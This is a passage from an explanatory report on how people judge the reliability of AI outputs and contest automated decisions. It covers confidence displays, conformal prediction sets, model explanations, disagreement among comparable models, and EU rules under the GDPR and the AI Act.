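Chatbots usually don't show their confidence as a percentage, so users have to infer an answer's reliability from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments, 301 participants read a language model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

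| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence contained useful information that was missing from the text. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. These models are several generations old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current chatbots.

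In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the model's explanations. People believed answers that began with "I am sure" the most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and the least in answers with no explanation. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was.

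To simulate wording that matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only those earlier responses where a participant had happened to see a hedge that suited it. In this selection, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. However, nobody used a chatbot that hedged in this way throughout.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve, because they didn't know enough to correct the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Unlike these participants, a patient who recognizes that an answer is doubtful can ask a pharmacist, so matched wording may be more useful in practice than it was in the experiment.

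Hedges that don't track the model's confidence are less promising. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Hedges also don't always make a text less credible. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites studies of human writing in which hedges weakened arguments but made descriptions of medical research seem more trustworthy. A chatbot that hedged everything might therefore gain trust in some fields without helping readers choose between its answers.

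### Sets of possible answers

A conformal prediction set, described earlier, grows longer when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a randomized trial with 450 people and three tasks. One third of the participants had no help, one third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one third saw conformal sets.

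| Task | Accuracy of the model's top answer | Average size of the conformal set | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 83% | 1.7 | 94% |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 67% | 2.5 | 92% |
| Classify a name in a sentence | 91% | 1.8 | 98% |

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people who always saw three answers. The three-answer lists contained the right answer about as often as the conformal sets did, so the difference is good evidence that people can use a signal of doubt. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer.

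But the model alone would have classified 67% of the emotions correctly, and it also beat the assisted people at classifying names. The assisted people did better than the model only on the photographs. The trial had no group that saw a single answer with a percentage, so we can't tell from it whether sets are better than ordinary confidence figures.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with other ways of showing a model's predictions. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 categories. Participants saw no prediction, the top prediction with its score, the top ten with their scores, or a conformal set. On ordinary images, sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. On images distorted by blur, snow or frost, which were unlike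 the model's training data, sets gave some advantage.

This is probably because the sets grew when the other displays failed. For the hardest distorted images, the top ten predictions included the right label only 20% to 60% of the time, while the sets included it 90% of the time. But the sets contained 30 to 91 labels on average, which is a lot to search through. The conformal guarantee doesn't hold for distorted images, so the sets may not do as well under another kind of distribution shift.

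People may also do better if they have to choose from the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 participants sorted images into 16 categories. Those who had to pick an answer from the set were more accurate than those who could go outside it. But if a doctor knows the right diagnosis and the set leaves it out, this rule makes her give a wrong one. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez developed a method to limit how often this happens and found that limiting it can lower average accuracy.

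In the experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), prediction sets mostly made people more accurate but could widen the gap in accuracy between groups of cases. Using a separate threshold for each group, so that the sets contain the right answer equally often for every group, made the gap wider. This is probably because groups on which the model does badly then get longer sets, which help less. A bank that equalizes coverage between employees and self-employed applicants should therefore check whether its officers' decisions improve for both groups.

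*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also argues that the best way to act on a set with several answers is underdefined. For example, a patient who needs 90% confidence in a diagnosis before she acts can't tell from a set of two whether either one reaches 90%, even if such sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time.

### Explanations

In a second experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy replaced the confidence figure with a chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. The chart changed neither how often people followed the model nor how accurate they were, although many developers hope that such explanations will reveal bad predictions. Only nine people saw the chart, so this result alone proves little, but later work mostly agrees with it.

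In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8%, after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, while their confidence increased. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have made most of the possible improvement by following its answers, but the explanations didn't persuade them to.

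More persuasive explanations can do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions that a language model explained in different styles. People relied on the AI more when it gave an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and accuracy didn't change meaningfully. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a similar result by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations but no more accurate than they were with confidence figures alone.

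Explanations don't always increase reliance. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice made people slightly more confident, and explanations had no further effect on their confidence.

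An explanation could still help by making the output easier to check. In the earlier payoff example, checking reduced the payoff by 30 and was worthwhile when the output's chance of being right was between 30% and 96.7%. If the explanation names the exact passage in a drug leaflet, so that checking reduces the payoff by only 5, checking is worthwhile between 5% and 99.4%. At a 90% chance of being right, the patient's average gain from checking rises from 60 to 85. An explanation that only sounds convincing makes her less likely to check without making checking any easier.

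A convincing explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such explanations may give people unjustified confidence or hide the ways a model fails. That is another reason to prefer explanations that point to evidence people can check.

### Answering first, delays and rewards

Changing the procedure might work better than adding information. A person who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In many of the experiments above, including the income predictions, the city photographs and the card game, every participant answered first, so we can't tell from them whether answering first helps. Likewise, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy made everyone wait ten seconds before submitting a prediction, so we don't know what effect the delay had.

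Some evidence suggests that guided reflection helps. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Because participants got both, the benefit may have come from the reflection, the explanations or the combination.

The experiments in the previous section suggested that immediate feedback does more than payment to help people reject wrong advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin, which similarly found that whether people accepted an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. An organization that can tell its staff how past outputs turned out should probably do that before it redesigns the display.

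### How large the gains are, and for whom

When the AI is much better than the person, even a well-designed combination of the two adds little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied tasks where AI beat people by about 20 percentage points on average. The researchers calibrated the AI's confidence and used it to decide which cases to pass to people. Their best combination was right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone, because the AI's confidence wasn't a reliable guide to which cases people would do better on.

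They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on low-confidence cases, where human help should matter most. This helped mainly when the AI's first answer was already right, raising people's accuracy by 17.4 points. When the first answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

Specialists may instead rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, the doctors were wrong and the AI right in 1,384 cases, but they adopted its advice in only 139. In another 569 cases, the doctors were right and the AI wrong, and they kept their own view in 487. The advice corrected 139 errors and caused 82. Always following the AI in these cases would have corrected 1,384 errors and caused 569. Doctors who favour their own judgement this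 strongly need a display that makes them more likely to accept good advice, which a low-confidence warning won't do.

Showing confidence has most clearly helped nonspecialists on classification tasks. Conformal sets helped them on all three of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, and confidence percentages that matched the AI's accuracy helped them more than inflated or understated ones. There is much less evidence on professionals, and the evidence on explanations is mostly negative. A loan officer or patient still needs evidence beyond the displayed confidence or explanation to catch an error shown with high confidence.

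## What would show that the output in a disputed decision was unreliable?

The people checking outputs will miss some wrong ones, so the affected person may have to challenge the decision afterwards. To do that, a rejected loan applicant needs evidence about his own case, because the model's average error rate is the same for everyone.

As described in the first section, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two claims he might make: that he would have repaid, or that the facts put his chance of repaying above the bank's threshold, $\tau$. To define these claims, they compare three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means rejection:

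- The decision that fits his true state is $d^* = y$, where $y$ is 1 if he would repay.
- The decision that the facts support is $d = 1$ if $p(x) > \tau$, where $p(x)$ is the share of people with his features $x$ who repay.
- The bank's actual decision is $\hat d = 1$ if $\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$, where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde x$ are the features on record.

A rejection is wrong about the applicant's true state if $d^* = 1$, and wrong about what the facts support if $d = 1$. Whether $d = 1$ depends on which features the bank uses, so the bank's list of features determines the reference class.

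Both standards are the bank's own, so an applicant who thinks an 80% threshold is too strict has a different complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues use only the bank's standards because the two sides will settle most disputes by negotiation, and a bank that stands by its standards should accept evidence that it failed to meet them.

### What explanations can prove

Many researchers expect explanations of the model to provide evidence that an output was unreliable. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common types. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to a loan applicant's features that would have changed the decision. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for slightly altered versions of the case, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight. Anchors finds a rule, such as "little in the current account and a loan of more than 31 months", under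 which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases.

One example comes from German credit records. A model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 in credit but would have approved him for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make a loan easier to get, so the model has made a mistake, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the rejection.

A small counterexample shows how this can happen. Suppose each applicant has one feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which equals the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the approval threshold is 50%. The model's estimate is $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ otherwise. An applicant with $x = 0.20$ gets an estimate of 40%, so the bank rejects him. A similar applicant with $x = 0.26$ gets 52%, so the bank approves her. The two should get the same decision, so the rejected applicant can prove that one of the two decisions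 was wrong. But the wrong decision was the approval, since she has only a 26% chance of repaying.

The proofs for the other two methods follow the same pattern. If LIME gives a feature the wrong sign and the linear formula fits well enough, the model's estimate must be off somewhere nearby, though the error may be too small to put anyone on the wrong side of the threshold. If an Anchors rule conflicts with a valid reason for approval, some similar case must have received the wrong decision, though not necessarily the applicant's.

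The model in the 1,382 example was also poor. It was right on 68% of test cases, but 70% of the people in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. Someone the model rejected would have a stronger argument by citing its poor accuracy than by citing an odd explanation.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to reverse the decision. An odd explanation can still be useful for starting a review. If an applicant was refused a loan but would have been approved by asking for more money, that seems a good reason to review the refusal.

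### Comparable models that disagree

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as grounds for reversal is disagreement among equally good models, which an earlier section explained how to measure. Suppose the bank trains 100 comparable models, and 62 reject the applicant while 38 approve him. On the recorded facts, either approval or rejection is the right decision. If approval is right, 62 of the models are wrong. If rejection is right, 38 are wrong. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about him. In general,

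$$P(\hat d \ne d) \;\ge\; \min\{P(\hat d = 1),\ P(\hat d = 0)\}$$

where the probabilities refer to the random choice of model.

This lower bound depends on three assumptions. The recorded facts must be correct. The bank must have no good reason to prefer the model it used, such as a better record on recent applicants. And the models must be a random sample from those the bank could equally well have ended up with. Freiesleben and colleagues count models with similar accuracy as comparable only if they come from the same development process and differ just in choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as the random starting point.

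The 38% is also an estimate, because it comes from only 100 models. The share of all comparable models that would approve him could be from about 29% to 48%. When the true split is close to even, the estimate tends to be too low, because the bound always uses the smaller side of the sample. If all comparable models split 50 to 50, the smaller side of a 100-model sample would be about 46 on average.

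The applicant can't conclude that his own rejection has a 38% chance of being wrong. Suppose other evidence suggests there is only a 10% chance that approval is the right decision. A randomly drawn model is then wrong with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.62 + 0.9 \times 0.38 \approx 0.40$$

which is consistent with the bound. But his rejection has only a 10% chance of being wrong, and most of the 40% comes from models that would have wrongly approved him. Nor does the split show that he would repay. With an 80% threshold, his chance of repaying might be 81% or 60%.

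He can show that the bank's data and methods didn't settle his case, so the result depended on which model the bank happened to use. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who call this a "crisis of justifiability". This seems a strong argument for reviewing the decision, but a weaker one for automatic approval.

### Wrong input data

Errors in the input are easier to argue about. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an outdated employment status, a credit history with duplicate entries and a court record that belongs to someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the correct facts and the model then approves him, the bank has to reverse the decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. If the model still rejects him, the error didn't affect the decision.

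Comparing models won't reveal an input error, because all 100 receive the same wrong facts. An explanation may not reveal it either. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. Suppose the bank's limit is 40%, and its records show her paying €1,800 a month on an income of €4,000, which is 45%. She has paid off a loan that cost €400 a month, so the true figure is 35%. If the bank tells her she would have qualified with a ratio of 40%, she can work out that its records are wrong. It would be equally true to tell her that she would have qualified with €500 more income, but that wouldn't reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data on file and asking them to confirm it.

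### Facts the model never considered

The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model didn't use. If a professor accuses a student of having a chatbot write her essay because a detector flagged it, the student can produce drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The detector may have been right about what the text alone suggested, but the professor now has other evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and say it is often the closest one can get to showing that a decision was wrong about someone's true state.

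The new fact has to move the probability across the threshold, and showing that the model's apparent reason doesn't apply may not do that. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often get too little iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so Huang and Grote argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. But thalassemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction may still be right for a different reason.

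Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker can work out the exact probabilities with and without it. As stated, this holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose the bank's usual features give each of 200 applicants an 82% chance of repaying. With an 80% threshold, the bank approves them all, and 36 default. New evidence divides them into 100 people with an 89% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The bank approves the first group, of whom 11 default, and rejects the second, of whom 75 would have repaid. It now makes 86 wrong decisions instead of 36.

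If the 80% threshold reflects the bank's costs, meaning that a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank still gains from the evidence. It therefore has a reason to consider all the evidence it can get, but doing so won't necessarily reduce wrongful rejections.

In practice, the bank also has no model that includes the new fact. The applicant has to explain why and how much it matters, and the two sides negotiate.

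### How much weight an unreliable output deserves

For the student, the question is how strongly the detector's flag suggests that she cheated. Suppose the detector flags 80% of essays that a chatbot wrote and 1% of essays that students wrote themselves, and that 10% of students cheat. Of 1,000 students, 100 cheat, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 9 of the 900 honest students. The probability that a flagged student cheated is

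$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 0.90$$

Now suppose that the detector flags 10% of honest essays by students who write as she does. Among 1,000 such students, it flags 90 honest ones along with 80 who cheated, so the probability that a flagged student cheated falls to 80/170, or 47%. The student has shown that the flag is much weaker evidence than the professor believed, though not that it was wrong.

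The drafts change the probability further. Suppose a convincing version history is ten times as common among honest students as among cheaters, whether or not the detector flagged them.

| Evidence | Honest essays flagged: 1% | Honest essays flagged: 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 90% | 47% |
| Flag and version history | 47% | 8% |

The professor might reasonably still have doubts at 47%, but at 8% little still supports the accusation. The factor of ten is a guess, and it would shrink if cheaters learned to fake a history.

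To find out how often the detector wrongly flags students like her, someone has to run it on essays that such students wrote under supervision. A small test can't show that the rate is low. If the detector flagged none of 50 essays, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, and at 6% the probability that she cheated would be 60%.

This is why information about uncertainty can help someone contest a decision even though it doesn't explain how the model works. Huang and Grote accept it as a possible basis for a challenge. For example, if the detector's documentation says its results are doubtful for short essays or second-language writers, the student can ask for a review without knowing which words triggered the detector.

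### Letting the affected person test the model

An applicant who receives a single explanation may not get the one he needs. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, such as "What if this loan weren't on my record?" Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access.

Letting an applicant ask how the output would change if the facts were different would help most when he suspects an input error, because he then knows what to ask. Otherwise, he may not know which facts matter, or may need to change several at once. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them. The number of questions also has to be limited, because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private information about others. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model and earlier disputes could help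 people choose their questions. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and leave open how much cost is reasonable.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes a similar proposal and adds figures from 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those without access.

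These figures are weak evidence of how much access helps. Stewart classified all the cases alone and notes that cases that reach court are probably unusual. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about how the system behaved. Someone with a strong case can usually do that, so some of the difference may come from the strength of the cases.

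### The right to be an exception

All three kinds of evidence require the affected person to find something wrong. Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that the burden should instead fall on the decision maker, who shouldn't assume that a model suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before causing serious harm, the decision maker should have good grounds to believe that this person isn't an exception.

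An assessment of the output would have to weigh individualization, uncertainty and harm. Individualization is how much information about the person the model takes into account. Uncertainty is what remains unknown, including what no extra information could settle. Harm is what the decision would do to the person, and the more serious it is, the more certainty the decision maker needs. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of deciding at birth whether to imprison someone for life because they might commit murder, which no amount of information about the newborn could justify.

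This resembles the payoff rule from an earlier section, where the required probability rises with the loss from acting on a wrong output. The main difference is that Cen and Raghavan would also count the harm to the person the decision affects. A bank that sets its threshold from its own profits leaves out the harm to a rejected applicant, who may lose a house. Cen and Raghavan don't say how to measure that harm, so their test gives no definite threshold.

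A decision maker can violate this right without making a mistake. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would be right by chance, but the method would still be unacceptable. Because a violation doesn't require a mistake, the right helps people who can never prove one, such as a defendant who was denied bail and so can't show that he would have appeared in court. A model can also make a mistake about someone even though the decision maker took proper care.

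Cen and Raghavan suggest a three-stage process based on US employment law. The affected person first shows that the decision maker neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decision maker can reply that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed others too much. The person can then win by describing a better procedure that avoids those problems.

### Would every decision near a threshold be open to challenge?

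Any threshold will have people just below it, and comparable models will often disagree about them. If such disagreement were enough to reverse a decision, the bank would in effect have a lower threshold, and the people just below the new one would have the same complaint.

The number of such cases may be manageable, as it was in Singh and Castillo's Catalan prison study, where all the models agreed about most people. The researchers propose using each inmate's lowest score. They call this a built-in appeal, because inmates get what a successful objection would have won them without having to understand the scoring. They justify it by the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. That principle fits prisons better than loans, since a bank doesn't punish the people it rejects.

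A bank loses little by approving applicants near its lending threshold. Suppose it earns 100 from a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default, so it breaks even when an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. Lending to someone with a 79% chance costs it 5 on average, and lending to someone with an 81% chance earns it 5. If the models disagree because all their estimates are close to 80%, the bank can approve the applicant at almost no cost.

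If the estimates range from 50% to 95%, the average result could be anything from a loss of 150 to a gain of 75. The bank should then look for more information before deciding.

### Human decisions vary too

Huang and Grote discuss the worry that people demand more of algorithms than of traditional decision making. Two loan officers may also disagree about the same applicant, and that is a reason to allow challenges to their decisions too. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found that the submitters thought contesting an algorithm's decision required the same processes as contesting a person's.

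One difference, according to Cen and Raghavan, is that many organisations can use the same model. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject her about six times in a million. If they all use the same model, all ten will reject her 30% of the time. Human employers share some prejudices, so the real difference is smaller, but a candidate misjudged by one person usually has a better chance elsewhere than one misjudged by a shared model.

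When people make the final decision, disagreement between models may not affect it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 with each application, produced by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The two models disagreed on the score for more than 70% of applicants. Yet showing the higher score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the scores differed substantially.

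Therefore, even if a rejected applicant proved that the other model would have scored her higher, she would have shown little about why the university rejected her. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cutoff. When applicants below a threshold are rejected automatically, by contrast, the score alone determines the result. If a person made the decision with a model's help, anyone who contests it has to show that the output influenced the decision.

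### Who chooses the models and explanations?

The bank usually produces the evidence, and it may not want the applicant to win. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit records. A bank can therefore choose the one least useful to the applicant without lying. For a typical person, fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

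Explanations can also look reasonable when the model has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to 96% accuracy on breast cancer data and another on the same data with random labels. The two models' charts of how much each feature contributed were hard to tell apart. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

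The same problem affects comparisons between models. A bank that wants to hide conflicts between its models can train all 100 on identical records. In experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues, models trained this way agreed too often. An applicant's expert could train thousands of models and present only those that approve the applicant. To prevent both, Freiesleben and colleagues require a random sample of models, drawn without regard to the applicant's features. The simplest way to ensure this is for the bank to set the procedure and train the models when it adopts the system, before it knows who will complain. With every rejection, the bank could then report how many models approved the applicant and how many rejected them.

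## What can an affected person find out about the output used against them?

A rejected loan applicant who wants to contest the decision needs facts that the bank holds, such as his score, the data behind it and how often the model was wrong about people like him. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives him some of these. The EU's newer AI Act will add duties for the companies involved, but the EU has postponed most of the relevant duties. In the United States, borrowers have a right to reasons for a rejection, and some criminal defendants can get a tool's error rates.

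### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision.

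The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, because one company often computes a score and another makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of this gap in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the decisions.

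SCHUFA's method assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did. OQ therefore faced the reference class problem without knowing which characteristics defined her group.

The CJEU ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with a low score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how the agency computed it.

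Whether the ruling applies still depends on how closely lenders follow the score. If a bank's officers often approve applicants with low scores, the agency can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. An applicant rarely knows how often that happens, so he may not know whether he has these rights.

### The right to an explanation

Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For automated decisions, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her implied very good credit, which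 didn't fit the refusal.

A Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK needed. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It ruled that the agency must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

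That would be a counterfactual explanation, which can't prove that a decision was wrong, as the previous section explained. If the agency told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she would learn what the model responds to, but not whether people at her address pay their bills. Similarly, the expert's list of other people's scores could show whether the agency applied the same rule to everyone, but not whether the rule predicted well.

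The ruling is more useful for finding errors in the record. CK has a right to see her data so that she can check it, and to see the credit profile that led to the refusal. If that profile differs from the score the agency sent her, the agency must explain why.

### Trade secrets

According to the CJEU, a company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

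So an authority can check the agency's account against the calculation even if CK never sees it. But the process can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025.

### Does the GDPR cover all three kinds of evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues say people "arguably" already have rights to the three kinds of evidence they consider grounds for reversing a decision: disagreement among comparable models, wrong input data and relevant facts that the model ignored. Their case is strongest for input data, since Article 15 gives people access to their own data. Article 22 lets an applicant express his point of view, so he can also submit facts the model ignored, but it doesn't specify how much weight the bank must give them.

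The case for access to disagreement among models is much weaker. Freiesleben and colleagues base it on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on Recital 71 in the GDPR's introduction, which states that companies should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, though the CJEU relied on this one in SCHUFA when it described the safeguards that a national law authorising automated decisions must contain.

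A duty to minimise errors doesn't clearly include a duty to tell an applicant how 99 other models would have scored him. The CJEU's later ruling covers the procedure the company actually applied, and the other 99 models don't exist if the bank trained only one.

Freiesleben and colleagues also think the right to an explanation may include letting people test the model with different inputs. The CJEU's suggestion about different data comes close to this, but it would let the company choose which changes to describe, so the company could pick the least helpful ones.

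Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would be costly and could expose company secrets, but argue that the right to contest a decision is effectively meaningless without this evidence, and that a company unable to provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This is a good argument for stronger rules, but a court today might not order a company to provide the evidence. The rules may also change, since proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

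### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, hiring and education, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, such as a bank that uses it.

| Article | What it requires | Who receives the information or uses the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
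| 13 | Instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and its limitations | Deployers |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and override its outputs | The deployer's staff |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the measures used stated in the instructions | Deployers |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected persons |

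Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the European Commission defined accuracy in its request for technical standards as the ability to perform the intended task, and called the share of correct predictions only one possible measure of it.

Article 14 requires the system's design to enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on its outputs. Awareness may not be enough, though, since in Li and colleagues' experiment, telling people that an AI was overconfident didn't improve their overall results.

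### Must providers report performance for individuals?

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires performance information about individuals as well as whole datasets. Article 13 lists the system's performance "regarding specific persons" among the contents of the instructions, and Annex IV lists similar information for the technical documentation for authorities. Since a provider can't know whom a bank will assess, Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that the provider supply a tool that computes a conflict ratio for every applicant. The bank could then have a person review applicants about whom comparable models disagree.

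This reading is possible but uncertain. When Frohnapfel and colleagues quote the two provisions, they leave out the words "or groups of persons", which follow "specific persons" in both. A provider could therefore report accuracy by age group and argue that it has complied. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate".

Frohnapfel and colleagues call individual-level performance information a requirement in their summary, but in their detailed analysis they write only that performance information "might include" the individual level. They note that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the individuals and that their advice to deployers goes beyond current obligations. Technical standards will largely settle how providers must measure performance, and these were still unfinished when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote.

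Even if courts accepted this reading, the provider would owe the information to deployers and authorities, and the applicant would still need a separate right to see it.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13, 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original date for credit scoring was 2 August 2026.

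A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore still be using an exempt credit model in 2028.

The start date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet, or that the exemption for older systems covers Article 86. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation now, but a court may not enforce that right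 before December 2027.

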